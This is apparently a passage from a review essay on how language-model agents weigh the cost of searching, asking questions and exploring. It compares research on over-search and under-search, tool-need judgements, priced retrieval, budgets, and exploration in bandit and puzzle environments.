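Agents can also fill a gap without asking. An agent that doesn't know which attendance file to use can list the contents of the folder, and if it finds only one, it doesn't need to interrupt the user. A count of questions would miss this. Pu and colleagues partly allow for it, because their benign variants include gaps that agents can reliably fill by looking. Trinh and colleagues exclude such cases by accepting only blockers whose answers can't be found or guessed. This restriction makes their results easier to interpret, but it removes the choice between asking and looking, which agents face constantly at work.

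## Searches and tool calls that cost something

An agent can look something up without interrupting anyone, but each lookup takes time and computing, and many search services charge a fee. Researchers can test whether a lookup was necessary by running the same task again with the tool switched off and seeing whether the model still gets the answer right. A model that answered from memory and got it wrong probably should have looked the answer up.

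An agent can make both mistakes in one run, because many tasks take several steps. Suppose an agent has to find out where the director of a certain film was born. It might search for the director's name, which it already knows, and then guess the birthplace incorrectly. An ideal agent would also have searched once, but for the birthplace.

### Over-search and under-search, step by step

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for both mistakes in R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two agents that other researchers had trained to use a search engine. Both agents were built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The questions came from four standard sets in which a typical question requires several facts.

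To find unnecessary searches, Wu and colleagues cut off the record of each run just before a search and had the agent answer from its own knowledge. If this answer matched the one it gave after searching, they counted the step as over-search. To find missing searches, they gave a stronger model, such as ChatGPT-4o, each query that the agent had answered from memory. If the two models' answers differed, they counted the step as under-search.

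| Agent | Over-search (share of steps with a search) | Under-search (share of steps without a search) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher | 20.2% | 63% |
| Search-R1 | 27.7% | 34.0% |

The over-search column gives a percentage of the steps in which a model searched, and the under-search column gives a percentage of the steps in which it relied on memory. R1-Searcher's under-search rate is about three times its over-search rate, but it may still have over-searched more often. If it searched in 100 steps and relied on memory in ten, for example, it over-searched about 20 times and under-searched about six times.

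The over-search rates are also weak evidence of whether the agents broke the net-value rule. An agent has to decide whether to search before it sees the result, but the test judges that decision afterwards. In the earlier example with settings A and B, an ideal agent pays 15 for the perfect answer, yet the test would count 70% of its purchases as unnecessary because the answer only confirms that A is right. By comparison, 20% to 28% is not obviously too high. The test also checks only whether the two answers match, so it counts a search as unnecessary even if the unchanged answer was wrong.

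Under-search is harder to justify. An error doesn't prove that a search would have helped, since the agent may have reasoned badly, the search might have found nothing useful, and the stronger model is sometimes wrong. But an error rate of 63% is hard to explain unless R1-Searcher often relied on its memory when it should have searched.

A cruder count shows the same difference between the agents. The MuSiQue question set lists how many facts each question requires. Search-R1 searched more times than that on 51.2% of the questions, while R1-Searcher did so on only 10.6%. R1-Searcher searched fewer times than the number of facts on 21.8% and got about an eighth of those right, compared with nearly a third when the two numbers matched. Since both agents start from the same model, most of the difference presumably comes from how their developers trained them.

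### Questions that no search can answer

A search can also do harm. Good's theorem rules this out for an ideal agent with free information, but a language model may misread what it finds. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested for this with 1,188 questions, half of which have no definite answer. Some of these are about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", or leave out a detail, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. The researchers matched the unanswerable questions with answerable ones of similar length and subject. A model gets an unanswerable question right if it declines to answer, expresses uncertainty or asks what the user meant.

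Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool. With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and every model gained at least ten points. On the unanswerable questions, the share that models correctly declined fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (Xie and colleagues describe these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative to the starting levels.)

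One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in how often models declined unanswerable questions. It declined 60.8% of them without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 points on average, though Kimi-K2's rose slightly. Search helped every model on answerable questions and made most of them only slightly worse on unanswerable ones.

Xie and colleagues attribute the damage to what the searches return. People write about what is known far more than about what isn't, so only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Models nearly always declined to answer when every document indicated this, and rarely when none did. Adding a line to the prompt saying that models could decline raised correct refusals from 50.2% to 60.2% across the six models tested, and lowered accuracy on answerable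 questions by only 1.5 points. This suggests that the models could often recognise an unanswerable question but took the search tool as a sign that they were expected to answer.

To compare benefits with costs, Xie and colleagues divide the total cost of a model's responses by the number of correct ones, and call the result tokens per correctness. Each question costs:

output tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × number of searches

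Search doubled the average number of tokens used per correct response, from 382 to 765. This average can rise even when the extra tokens are worthwhile. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 722 to 1,020 while the share of correct responses rose from 57.4% to 61.2%, which works out to roughly 5,500 tokens for each additional correct response. Whether that is too many depends on how much the user values a correct response, which the average doesn't measure.

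The charge of 500 tokens per search is also too low. Xie and colleagues base it on a fee of $5 per 1,000 searches and a price of $0.60 per million output tokens, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens.

Changing how many searches o4-mini could make gives better evidence of waste. Its overall accuracy rose from 57.4% with no searches to 60.9% with a limit of three, and was 60.1% with a limit of 19. Raising the limit from three to 19 nearly doubled tokens per correctness, from 4,661 to 9,120. An agent following the net-value rule would have made few of the extra searches. Both token figures are far above the 1,020 in the main comparison, which allowed ten searches, so the set-ups evidently differed.

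The models also used more tokens when the source was worse. With a collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia, tokens per correctness averaged 3.6 times as high as with an up-to-date Wikipedia, which Xie and colleagues attribute to additional searches. After one failed search, it may make sense to try again with different words, but repeated failures are evidence that the source doesn't contain the answer, so another search is less likely to help.

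### Does a model know when it needs a tool?

To search only when it helps, a model has to judge whether it would fail without the tool and whether the tool would help. *To Call or Not to Call* (Qinyuan Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurate these judgements are. The study gave seven models the same tasks with no tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could choose to use.

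A model truly needs the tool on a task if its score without the tool is below an acceptable level. The tool's true utility is the score with it minus the score without it. To measure perceived need, the researchers asked each model, without mentioning any tool, whether it could do the task alone. They took a voluntary call as a sign that the model expected the tool to be useful.

The table covers 500 tasks in which the model had to describe something people had mentioned in real chats, with web search as the tool. The scores measure factual accuracy, and the figures in brackets are the share of tasks on which the model searched. The last column takes the better of the first two results for each task, so it shows what a model could have achieved with perfect foresight.

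| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen-3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B-IT | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B-IT | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B-IT | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
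| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched, though searching would have helped it a lot, and Llama always searched, so both look like fixed habits. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the tasks, close to the ideal 39%, but scored no better than if it had never searched, which suggests that it mostly chose the wrong tasks. Its measured shortfall is probably too large, because GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, and the better of two attempts will beat a single attempt even if searching makes no difference.

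Search often made no difference, and sometimes it made the descriptions worse. It improved 44% of the descriptions that GPT-OSS-120B couldn't write well alone, but worsened 32% of those it could. The study also tested a calculator, whose usefulness depended heavily on the model using it. Llama3.2-3B scored 0.14 on a set of hard arithmetic problems when it was limited to using the calculator on 20% of them, but 0.02 when it had no limit and used it on 97%. The calculator's results were reliable, but Llama often failed to use it properly.

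The models' statements about needing help also poorly predicted whether they searched. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had said it needed help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it didn't. GPT-5.5 also overestimated its need for help in some cases and underestimated it in others.

Wu and colleagues then trained small classifiers to predict true need from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the task. For most of the six open models, the classifiers predicted need better than the model did when asked. Gemma scored 0.71 when a classifier chose which 40% of the descriptions to search for, and 0.67 when it made its own choices under the same limit. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the scores were 0.79 and 0.77. The gains are small, but they indicate that these models contain information about the limits of their own knowledge that their decisions don't fully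 reflect. Classifiers trained to predict the tool's utility did much worse, since utility also depends on what the tool will return.

When the number of calls was limited, the models used their calls on the wrong tasks, often exceeded explicit limits, and responded unevenly to information about costs. The standard for judging their choice of tasks was harsh, though, because the researchers compared each model's first calls, up to the limit, with the best possible set, which they could pick only after seeing every result.

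### Acting on a stated price

Researchers can test whether an agent responds to a penalty for gathering information by telling it the penalty. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) begins with a variant of Pandora's Box, in which exactly one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. Before guessing which box has the prize, the agent can check any of them, but each check multiplies the final reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, a correct guess is worth 0.8 after one check and 0.64 after two.

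If the agent guesses at once, its expected reward is *p*, the probability of the most likely box. If it checks first, it can get at most γ. Ding and colleagues' rule is therefore to guess if *p* is greater than γ and otherwise to check the most likely box. Guessing is always correct when *p* is greater than γ, but checking is not always correct otherwise. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and γ is 0.5, an immediate guess has an expected reward of 0.4. Checking the most likely box first gives only 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35, because the agent may still have to guess between the other two. Since following the rule is not always optimal, average reward is a safer measure of an agent's performance than how often it matches the rule.

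The agent in every test was Qwen3-8B, a small model that can reason at length before acting or answer directly. These are its results on 100 games:

| Condition | Matched the rule | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 100% | 0.649 |
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities given, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
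| Probabilities given, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

In one game, the three boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. Guessing the second box immediately would have had an expected reward of 0.68. With its reasoning switched off, the model checked the first box, which was the least likely, then the second, and then correctly guessed the third, for a reward of only 0.04.

No agent could follow the rule without knowing *p*, so the low scores when the agent isn't given the probabilities aren't evidence that it reasons badly. Given both the probabilities and time to reason, even a small model can make the trade-off almost perfectly.

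The researchers then used 1,000 trivia questions, which the agent could answer from memory or after one retrieval of documents. Retrieval multiplied the reward by γ, which varied from 0.1 to 0.65. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*(memory) without the documents and *p*(retrieval) with them, the optimal rule is to retrieve when:

γ × *p*(retrieval) ≥ *p*(memory)

Qwen3-8B answered 22.6% of questions correctly from memory and 57.8% with documents, so for an average question retrieval is worth the penalty only when γ is above about 0.39. Without reasoning, the model retrieved for 97.7% of questions whatever the penalty. With reasoning, it retrieved for 61.4% and responded only weakly to γ. Ding and colleagues report that it often answered if it had generated a plausible candidate and retrieved if it had not.

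When asked how likely it was to be right, the model gave estimates that differed from its true accuracy by 0.618 on average. Since the model was usually wrong, a gap this large means it was greatly overconfident. If it had acted on those estimates, it would hardly ever have retrieved, because retrieval was worth only about 0.38 even at the lowest price. Its actual decisions must therefore have depended on something other than its stated confidence and the price.

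Ding and colleagues corrected the confidence figures using questions with known answers, which reduced the average error to 0.029, and put the corrected figure for each question in the prompt. The agent then retrieved much more often when the penalty for retrieving was small and less often when it was large, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, perhaps partly because the unaided agent was already doing fairly well. A rule based only on the penalty, retrieving whenever γ was above 0.39, would have earned about 0.26. The unaided agent beat this, so it could probably tell to some extent which questions it could answer without retrieving.

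In the last task, the agent had to read a data file without knowing its format, such as which character separated the columns. It could run a test that revealed one feature of the format, or guess the format and run its code. The penalty for running code ranged from half as steep as the penalty for a test to four times as steep. The unaided agent always tested before first running code, whatever the penalties. When it was given probabilities for each format, which a separate program estimated from the file's name, it sometimes ran the code first, and did so more often when the penalty for running code was low. Its average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240.

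The unaided agent had no experience of what the file names implied, so testing first was not necessarily a mistake. The probabilities also have to be roughly right to help. In versions of the agent with further training, the average reward was 0.259 without probabilities, 0.268 with good ones, and 0.203 with confidently wrong ones.

### A budget is not a price

A developer may give the agent a budget instead of charging for each search. In *When Knowledge Is Not Free*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted web passages into three price levels: free sources such as Wikipedia (0), the general open web (1), and professional or restricted sources (4). A language model assigned these prices to the larger websites as rough proxies. At each step, the agent saw the question, the passages it had collected, the prices and its remaining budget, then either bought one more passage or answered the question.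 Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on general questions from Google users (Natural Questions) and on medical exam questions (MedQA). Answers were scored out of 100 by how closely they matched the reference answer.

| Agent and questions | Spent, budget 20 | Spent, budget 30 | Score, budget 20 | Score, budget 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general | 0.50 | 1.06 | 49.9 | 45.2 |
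| Qwen3-8B, medical | 5.08 | 4.72 | 68.0 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 13.47 | 15.54 | 46.8 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 18.39 | 27.01 | 60.0 | 56.0 |

On the medical questions, Llama spent about 90% of its budget at both levels, so its spending rose by about half when the budget did. Its scores didn't improve, and their apparent drops may be chance, because each score is based on only 100 questions and has a margin of error of about nine points. Qwen spent far less than it was allowed, and raising the budget changed its spending little. On the general questions, it scored about as well as Llama but bought or collected an average of about 2.5 passages, compared with Llama's 12.5.

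Wu and colleagues conclude that Llama treats a budget as something to use up. That describes its behaviour well, but the behaviour isn't clearly irrational. If the agent gets nothing for unspent money, it loses nothing by buying every passage that might help. The prompt also encouraged spending, since it told the agent to answer only when it had enough evidence or could afford nothing useful. Similarly, Qwen's thrift doesn't prove that it weighed the prices, because it may have decided sooner that it had enough evidence.

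A price per search and a budget test different abilities. An agent facing a price has to compare the value of each search with its cost, while one that can spend its budget freely only needs to recognise when more evidence won't change its answer. Llama seems to have been bad at recognising this, since it kept buying passages that didn't improve its answers.

### Leaving the calculation to a program

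If models make these comparisons unreliably, a program can make them instead. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied the formula for V to questions that an agent asks its user. The language model supplies the estimates, a program does the arithmetic, and the researchers set the payoffs and the price of a question. Before each move, the method works as follows:

1. The model lists the things the user might want, or takes a given list, and assigns each a probability.
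2. The program calculates the expected payoff of the best action on those probabilities.
3. The model proposes several questions with a limited set of answers, such as yes or no.
4. For each question, the model estimates how likely each answer is, and revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer.
5. The program calculates the expected payoff of acting after the answer, then subtracts the payoff of acting now and the price of the question.
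6. The agent asks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

The usual alternative is a confidence threshold, under which an agent asks until it is, say, 90% sure, regardless of the stakes. In one test, Dong and colleagues had the agent identify either an animal, with a payoff of 1, or a patient's disease, with a payoff of 10. If the agent is 80% sure, asking can raise its expected payoff by at most 0.2 for the animal and 2 for the disease. If each question subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, the agent should ask only about the disease, but a 90% threshold would make it ask about both.

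The other tests involved choosing a flight for a user with unknown preferences and shopping from a vague request. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. When the penalty for each question was high, its advantage reached 1.36 points on the researchers' payoff scale. The alternatives included fixed numbers of questions, confidence thresholds, and prompts that let the model decide when to stop. The method needed no tuning for each task, but someone still had to specify the payoffs and the penalty per question, which an ordinary user is unlikely to do.

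The method looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too early. It would decline the earlier check that was worth 10 on its own and cost 11, even though the option of repeating that check made it worth buying. The method also depends on consistent estimates from the model. Good's proof requires that the probabilities an agent expects to have after an answer average to its current ones. A language model isn't guaranteed to revise its probabilities this way, and if it doesn't, the program may overvalue some questions and undervalue others.

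The models could estimate what users wanted and how they would reply, but a program weighed the value against the price, as with Fisch and colleagues' router.

### Stated and unstated prices

*Search Wisely* set no penalty for searching, and in their main comparison, Xie and colleagues applied one only in their own calculations, so a model that searched too much by either standard wasn't disregarding a penalty it had been given. Xie and colleagues accept that the right amount of searching varies with the purpose, from casual chat, where people want a quick reply, to legal research, where they want everything relevant. An agent that weighed an unstated penalty would have to infer the purpose from the situation.

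Ding and colleagues, by contrast, told their agent exactly how gathering information would reduce its reward. When it also had reliable probabilities, the agent faced a well-defined mathematical problem and solved the simple version almost perfectly. This is good evidence that a small model can weigh the value of information against the penalty for getting it when someone sets out the comparison, but much weaker evidence that it does so in ordinary work, where nobody mentions a penalty or a probability. The notes about busy and available users in Pu and colleagues' experiment are an intermediate case, because they implied a penalty but also told the agent how to behave.

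The unaided agent's weak response to a stated price in the trivia test also has two possible explanations. The agent may have given the price little weight, or it may have been unable to use the price without a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. The second explanation fits better, because the agent began to follow the price once it had reliable probabilities, although its payoffs had not changed.

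## Exploration puzzles with a known best strategy

When an agent stops searching the web after two queries, nobody knows what a third would have found. If researchers build the environment themselves, they know what it contains and therefore how much the agent missed. They can also run a simple program that follows a sensible strategy on the same puzzle and see what it finds in the same number of tries. These puzzles bear little resemblance to office work, but they make it much easier to recognise when an agent explores too little.

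### Choosing between buttons

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several buttons. Each button gives a reward with its own fixed probability, which the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the result of the button it pressed.

Suppose the agent already knows that button A pays $1 half the time. Button B pays $1 either every time or never, and the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it pays every time. If the agent has only one press left, it should choose A, which is worth 50 cents on average against 40 cents for B. If it has ten presses, always choosing A earns $5 on average. Trying B first, and switching to A if B doesn't pay, earns an average of 0.4 × $10 + 0.6 × $4.50 = $6.70. The agent gives up an average of 10 cents on the first press, but it then knows which button is better for the other nine.

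One press reveals everything about B, but most bandits are noisier. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a version with five buttons, where the best button gives a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. A "greedy" program, which tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average so far, often fails. If the best button gives no reward on its first press and another button does, the program never returns to the best button, because its average stays at zero while the other button's average stays above zero. This happens in about 35% of games. Two standard algorithms avoid this problem. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) gives a bonus to buttons it has rarely pressed. Thompson sampling draws a plausible reward rate for each button based on the results so far, then presses the button with the highest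 draw.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play games of 100 presses. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the game in 50% of its games. The same happened in 48% of games for the greedy program, 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's press count and average reward. In longer games, this version abandoned the best button 3% of the time, compared with 12% when it was given the raw list of results instead of the summary. A few other versions had the opposite problem and kept pressing all five buttons about equally often.

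These failures did not show up in earnings over 100 presses. GPT-4's median game with the basic prompt earned more than UCB's, because an agent that happens to settle on the best button early wastes no presses on the others. Over 500 presses, the basic version fell well behind. The expected loss from committing early therefore grows with the number of presses left.

These models date from 2023, but some newer agents behave similarly. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two other agents to delegate work to, over 50 rounds. The UCB algorithm mostly settled on the better one. The language-model agents settled on one in the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

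Other recent models err in the opposite direction. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory with noisy measurements, where a high reading can reflect a good candidate or chance. With a fixed budget, an agent can test new candidates or retest promising ones. Three of five models spent most of their budget on retesting. On an artificial set of candidates, another model trusted single readings too much, and all five ended with a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy. The three that retested too much had run short of new candidates worth trying. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of untried candidates, they retested less, and two made much better choices on real protein data. This resembles Ji and colleagues' suggestion that agents ask when they can see a question to ask. An agent may neglect an option it would be willing to try because it hasn't thought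 of it.

### Three puzzles with traps

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, designed three puzzles in which an easy early success can distract the agent from a much better result. The agent has a fixed number of queries, called the interaction budget, and its score is the best result it finds, as a share of the best possible. A disappointing result therefore only uses up a query, and the agent loses nothing by using them all.

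- **HillSearch:** The agent looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10, and each query reveals the height at one point. The curve has seven decoy hills up to 5 units high and one narrow peak 20 units high. The peak rises above the tallest decoy over only about 2% of the range.
- **TreeSearch:** The agent looks for the highest reward in a branching tree, and can query only points next to those it has already visited. Six branches lead from the start, and each splits into five similar paths. In the three trap branches, rewards start at 2, rise by 1 for six steps, and then rise by 1 only every fourth step. In the three good branches, they start at 1 and rise by 4 at every step until they reach 45.
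- **MaxSatSearch:** The agent sets 15 switches on or off and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition that requires four particular switches to be set correctly. Changing one switch at a time usually gives no sign of progress towards it.

For comparison, JafariRaviz and colleagues wrote a program of a few lines for each puzzle. In HillSearch, the program spreads 80% of its queries randomly across the range and uses the rest near the highest point found. In TreeSearch, it picks the next point at random, favouring those that follow a high reward. In MaxSatSearch, it tries random settings for half its budget, then changes one switch at a time from the best setting so far.

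The table shows average scores over at least 40 runs of one example of each puzzle. The researchers report the same general pattern on 50 more examples.

| Agent | HillSearch, 36 queries | HillSearch, 48 | TreeSearch, 36 | TreeSearch, 48 | MaxSatSearch, 36 | MaxSatSearch, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
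| GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
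| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

An agent that stops at the tallest decoy in HillSearch scores about 0.24. GPT-5's average of 0.85 with 36 queries therefore suggests that it found the narrow peak in about 80% of its runs, while the program found it in about 92%. Because each run's score is nearly all or nothing, differences of 0.1 between averages can easily arise by chance. Chance may explain much of GPT-5's apparent decline when it had more queries.

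The gap on TreeSearch is much larger. Looking two steps into all six branches takes 12 queries, and over those two steps the reward rises from 1 to 5 in a good branch but only from 2 to 3 in a trap. Following a good branch to its end takes ten more queries, so an agent could reach the maximum with 22. GPT-5 had 36 queries and averaged 0.58. The smaller Qwen3-4B nearly matched the program when it had 48 queries, so exploring well in this puzzle doesn't seem to depend on general ability.

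GPT-5 ran with its reasoning effort set to minimal. The researchers tested longer reasoning only in three small models, and it gave no consistent benefit. GPT-5-mini did worse with it on all three puzzles, though the difference on MaxSatSearch was tiny. A lack of reasoning is therefore not enough to explain the poor scores, but we can't tell from this study how GPT-5 would do with more reasoning, or how later models would do.

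The comparison with the simple programs is also a little unfair. Spreading 80% of the queries across the range is an excellent way to find a narrow peak, and the researchers knew there was one. On a curve with only broad hills, refining the best early point would work well. An agent that expects such curves may have good reason to refine early, judged by net value, and its mistake would be expecting the wrong kind of curve.

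### Why splitting the budget should not help

Another experiment avoids this objection by comparing each model with itself. JafariRaviz and colleagues split a budget of 48 queries among two, three or four runs on the same puzzle. The runs shared no information, and the researchers kept the best result.

They proved that splitting the query budget across several runs can't beat the best strategy for a single run. A single run of 48 queries could make the same queries as four runs of 12 and find the same highest point on the hidden curve. The argument also works for the tree, since a single run can enter several branches. A single run can also use the results of its first 12 queries to choose the rest. If a model does better when its budget is split, its usual way of spending the full budget must be worse than another strategy available to it.

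Splitting helped in most cases, most clearly on TreeSearch. The last column below gives the expected score of a hypothetical agent that picks one of the six branches at random in each run and follows it as far as it can.

| Runs | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5-mini, minimal reasoning | GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | Imaginary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 48 queries | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
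| Two runs of 24 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Three runs of 16 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Four runs of 12 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The models' scores are close to those of an agent that never compares branches. Such an agent has a 1 in 2 chance of picking a trap in a single run, and a 1 in 16 chance of picking one every time in four runs. JafariRaviz and colleagues observed this behaviour directly in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which kept descending whichever branch it entered, whether or not the rewards were good.

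The size of the gain depends on the puzzle, however. Twelve queries are exactly enough to reach the end of a good branch, so a four-way split suits this tree perfectly. On MaxSatSearch, GPT-5 scored 0.78 with one run and 0.76 with four, and on HillSearch it gained only 0.03. More generally, if *q*(*x*) is the probability that a run with budget *x* succeeds, splitting the budget among *p* runs helps when:

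1 − (1 − *q*(*x*/*p*))^*p* > *q*(*x*)

For example, if a run of 48 queries succeeds 30% of the time and a run of 24 succeeds 20% of the time, two runs of 24 have a 36% chance of at least one success. Splitting helps when the second half of a long run adds little, as we would expect from an agent that commits early.

JafariRaviz and colleagues also tried replacing the history with periodic summaries, using only Qwen2.5-7B. With 48 queries, the best number of summaries raised its score from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. The summaries contained no new facts about the puzzle, but they did include guidance. On HillSearch, for example, they listed unexplored gaps and prompted the agent to consider whether it was stuck near a local peak. Some of the improvement may come from this guidance.

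### Separating exploration errors from exploitation errors

A low score can mean that an agent never found the good option, or that it found the option but used it poorly. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) divides the missing reward between these two failures by calculating how much the agent could have earned if it had made the best use of what it discovered. In one setting, Mistral Large missed 33% of the available reward, but poor exploration accounted for only 7 of those 33 percentage points. Of the 11 models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro explored better than an agent that acted at random.

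Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, count exploration and exploitation errors step by step. Their agent moves around a grid that it can see only one cell at a time. Some cells contain tasks. To finish, the agent has to find the tasks and complete them in a permitted order, since some count only after certain others are done. The tasks have meaningless names such as "D7UX", so the agent can't guess the order from general knowledge.

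At each step, Park and colleagues work out which moves could be useful:

- If the agent knows of no task that it could complete now, it should explore.
- If it has found the final task and can complete it, or has no cells left to explore, it should use what it knows.
- Otherwise, it may reasonably do either.

A move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any useful cell. An agent could still wander back and forth forever between two useful cells, moving closer to one of them each time. To catch this, the researchers keep a score for the steps since the agent last made progress:

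*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*

Here *c* is the number of loops the agent has closed, *e* is the number of times it has used the same passage after the first two, and *n* is the number of times it has visited the same cell after the first two. When several cells would be useful, a move that raises *S* is an error. An agent can therefore explore a dead end and come back without penalty, but not repeatedly. When exploring and exploiting were both reasonable, an error counts towards both totals.

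Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Differences in exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the models' success rates, while differences in exploitation error accounted for 0.6%. This partly follows from the design, because an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. The result also doesn't explain why some models explored badly.

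Park and colleagues changed the harness to add a running summary of the cells the agent had visited, the cells it knew it could reach but hadn't visited, and the tasks it could now complete. Everything in the summary was already in the agent's history. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration error fell from 0.297 to 0.053. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%, and its exploration error fell from 0.172 to 0.030. Most of the poor exploration measured in these two models was evidently a failure to keep track of where they had been and what was left to try.

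GPT-4.1 made fewer exploration errors and succeeded more often when the prompt included an instruction to prioritize unvisited cells than it did with the other prompts. Some of its errors with those prompts therefore came from its choice of strategy rather than from a limit on its ability to explore.

Familiar names had mixed effects. In a separate test about cooking pasta, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 15% of runs when the tasks had meaningless names and in 45% when they had names such as "Tomato Pasta". Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 25% of runs with both kinds of names, but made more exploration errors with the familiar ones. Each figure is based on only 20 runs, but the results suggest that background knowledge can help an agent decide where to look or lead it to rely on assumptions it hasn't checked.

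Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, so their success rates don't show that they explored differently. In the second half of a run, Gemini continued to visit new cells, while Opus tended to go straight to a known target. In one case, Opus stayed on familiar cells although an equally short route would have taken it through new ones. The new cells offered information without extra steps, but by Good's theorem even an ideal agent could be indifferent to them if nothing there could change its plans.

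### Why agents commit early

Poor record-keeping can't be the whole explanation. The agents in *Failing to Explore* had their full history in view, and noticing that a branch has stopped improving takes little record-keeping. JafariRaviz and colleagues point to earlier research in which language models stuck with their own mistakes. If an agent's first few moves influence its later ones in this way, a fresh run should help by removing that influence. The gains from splitting the budget fit this explanation, but they would also occur if the agent had a fixed habit of finishing whatever it started.

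Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, looked for a cause inside the model. They used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements to make new ones. It has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 attempts, Llama 3.1 8B found an average of 9 elements, Llama 3.1 70B found 25, GPT-4o found 35, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, found 177. Human players found 42.

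Pan and colleagues compared two strategies for choosing elements. A player can reduce uncertainty by choosing elements they have rarely used, or choose elements that are likely to open up many further combinations, which the researchers call empowerment. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People used both strategies. The three models that did worse than people relied mainly on uncertainty and gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave empowerment more weight than people did. Adding randomness to the models' choices made them try more new combinations, but most of these produced nothing.

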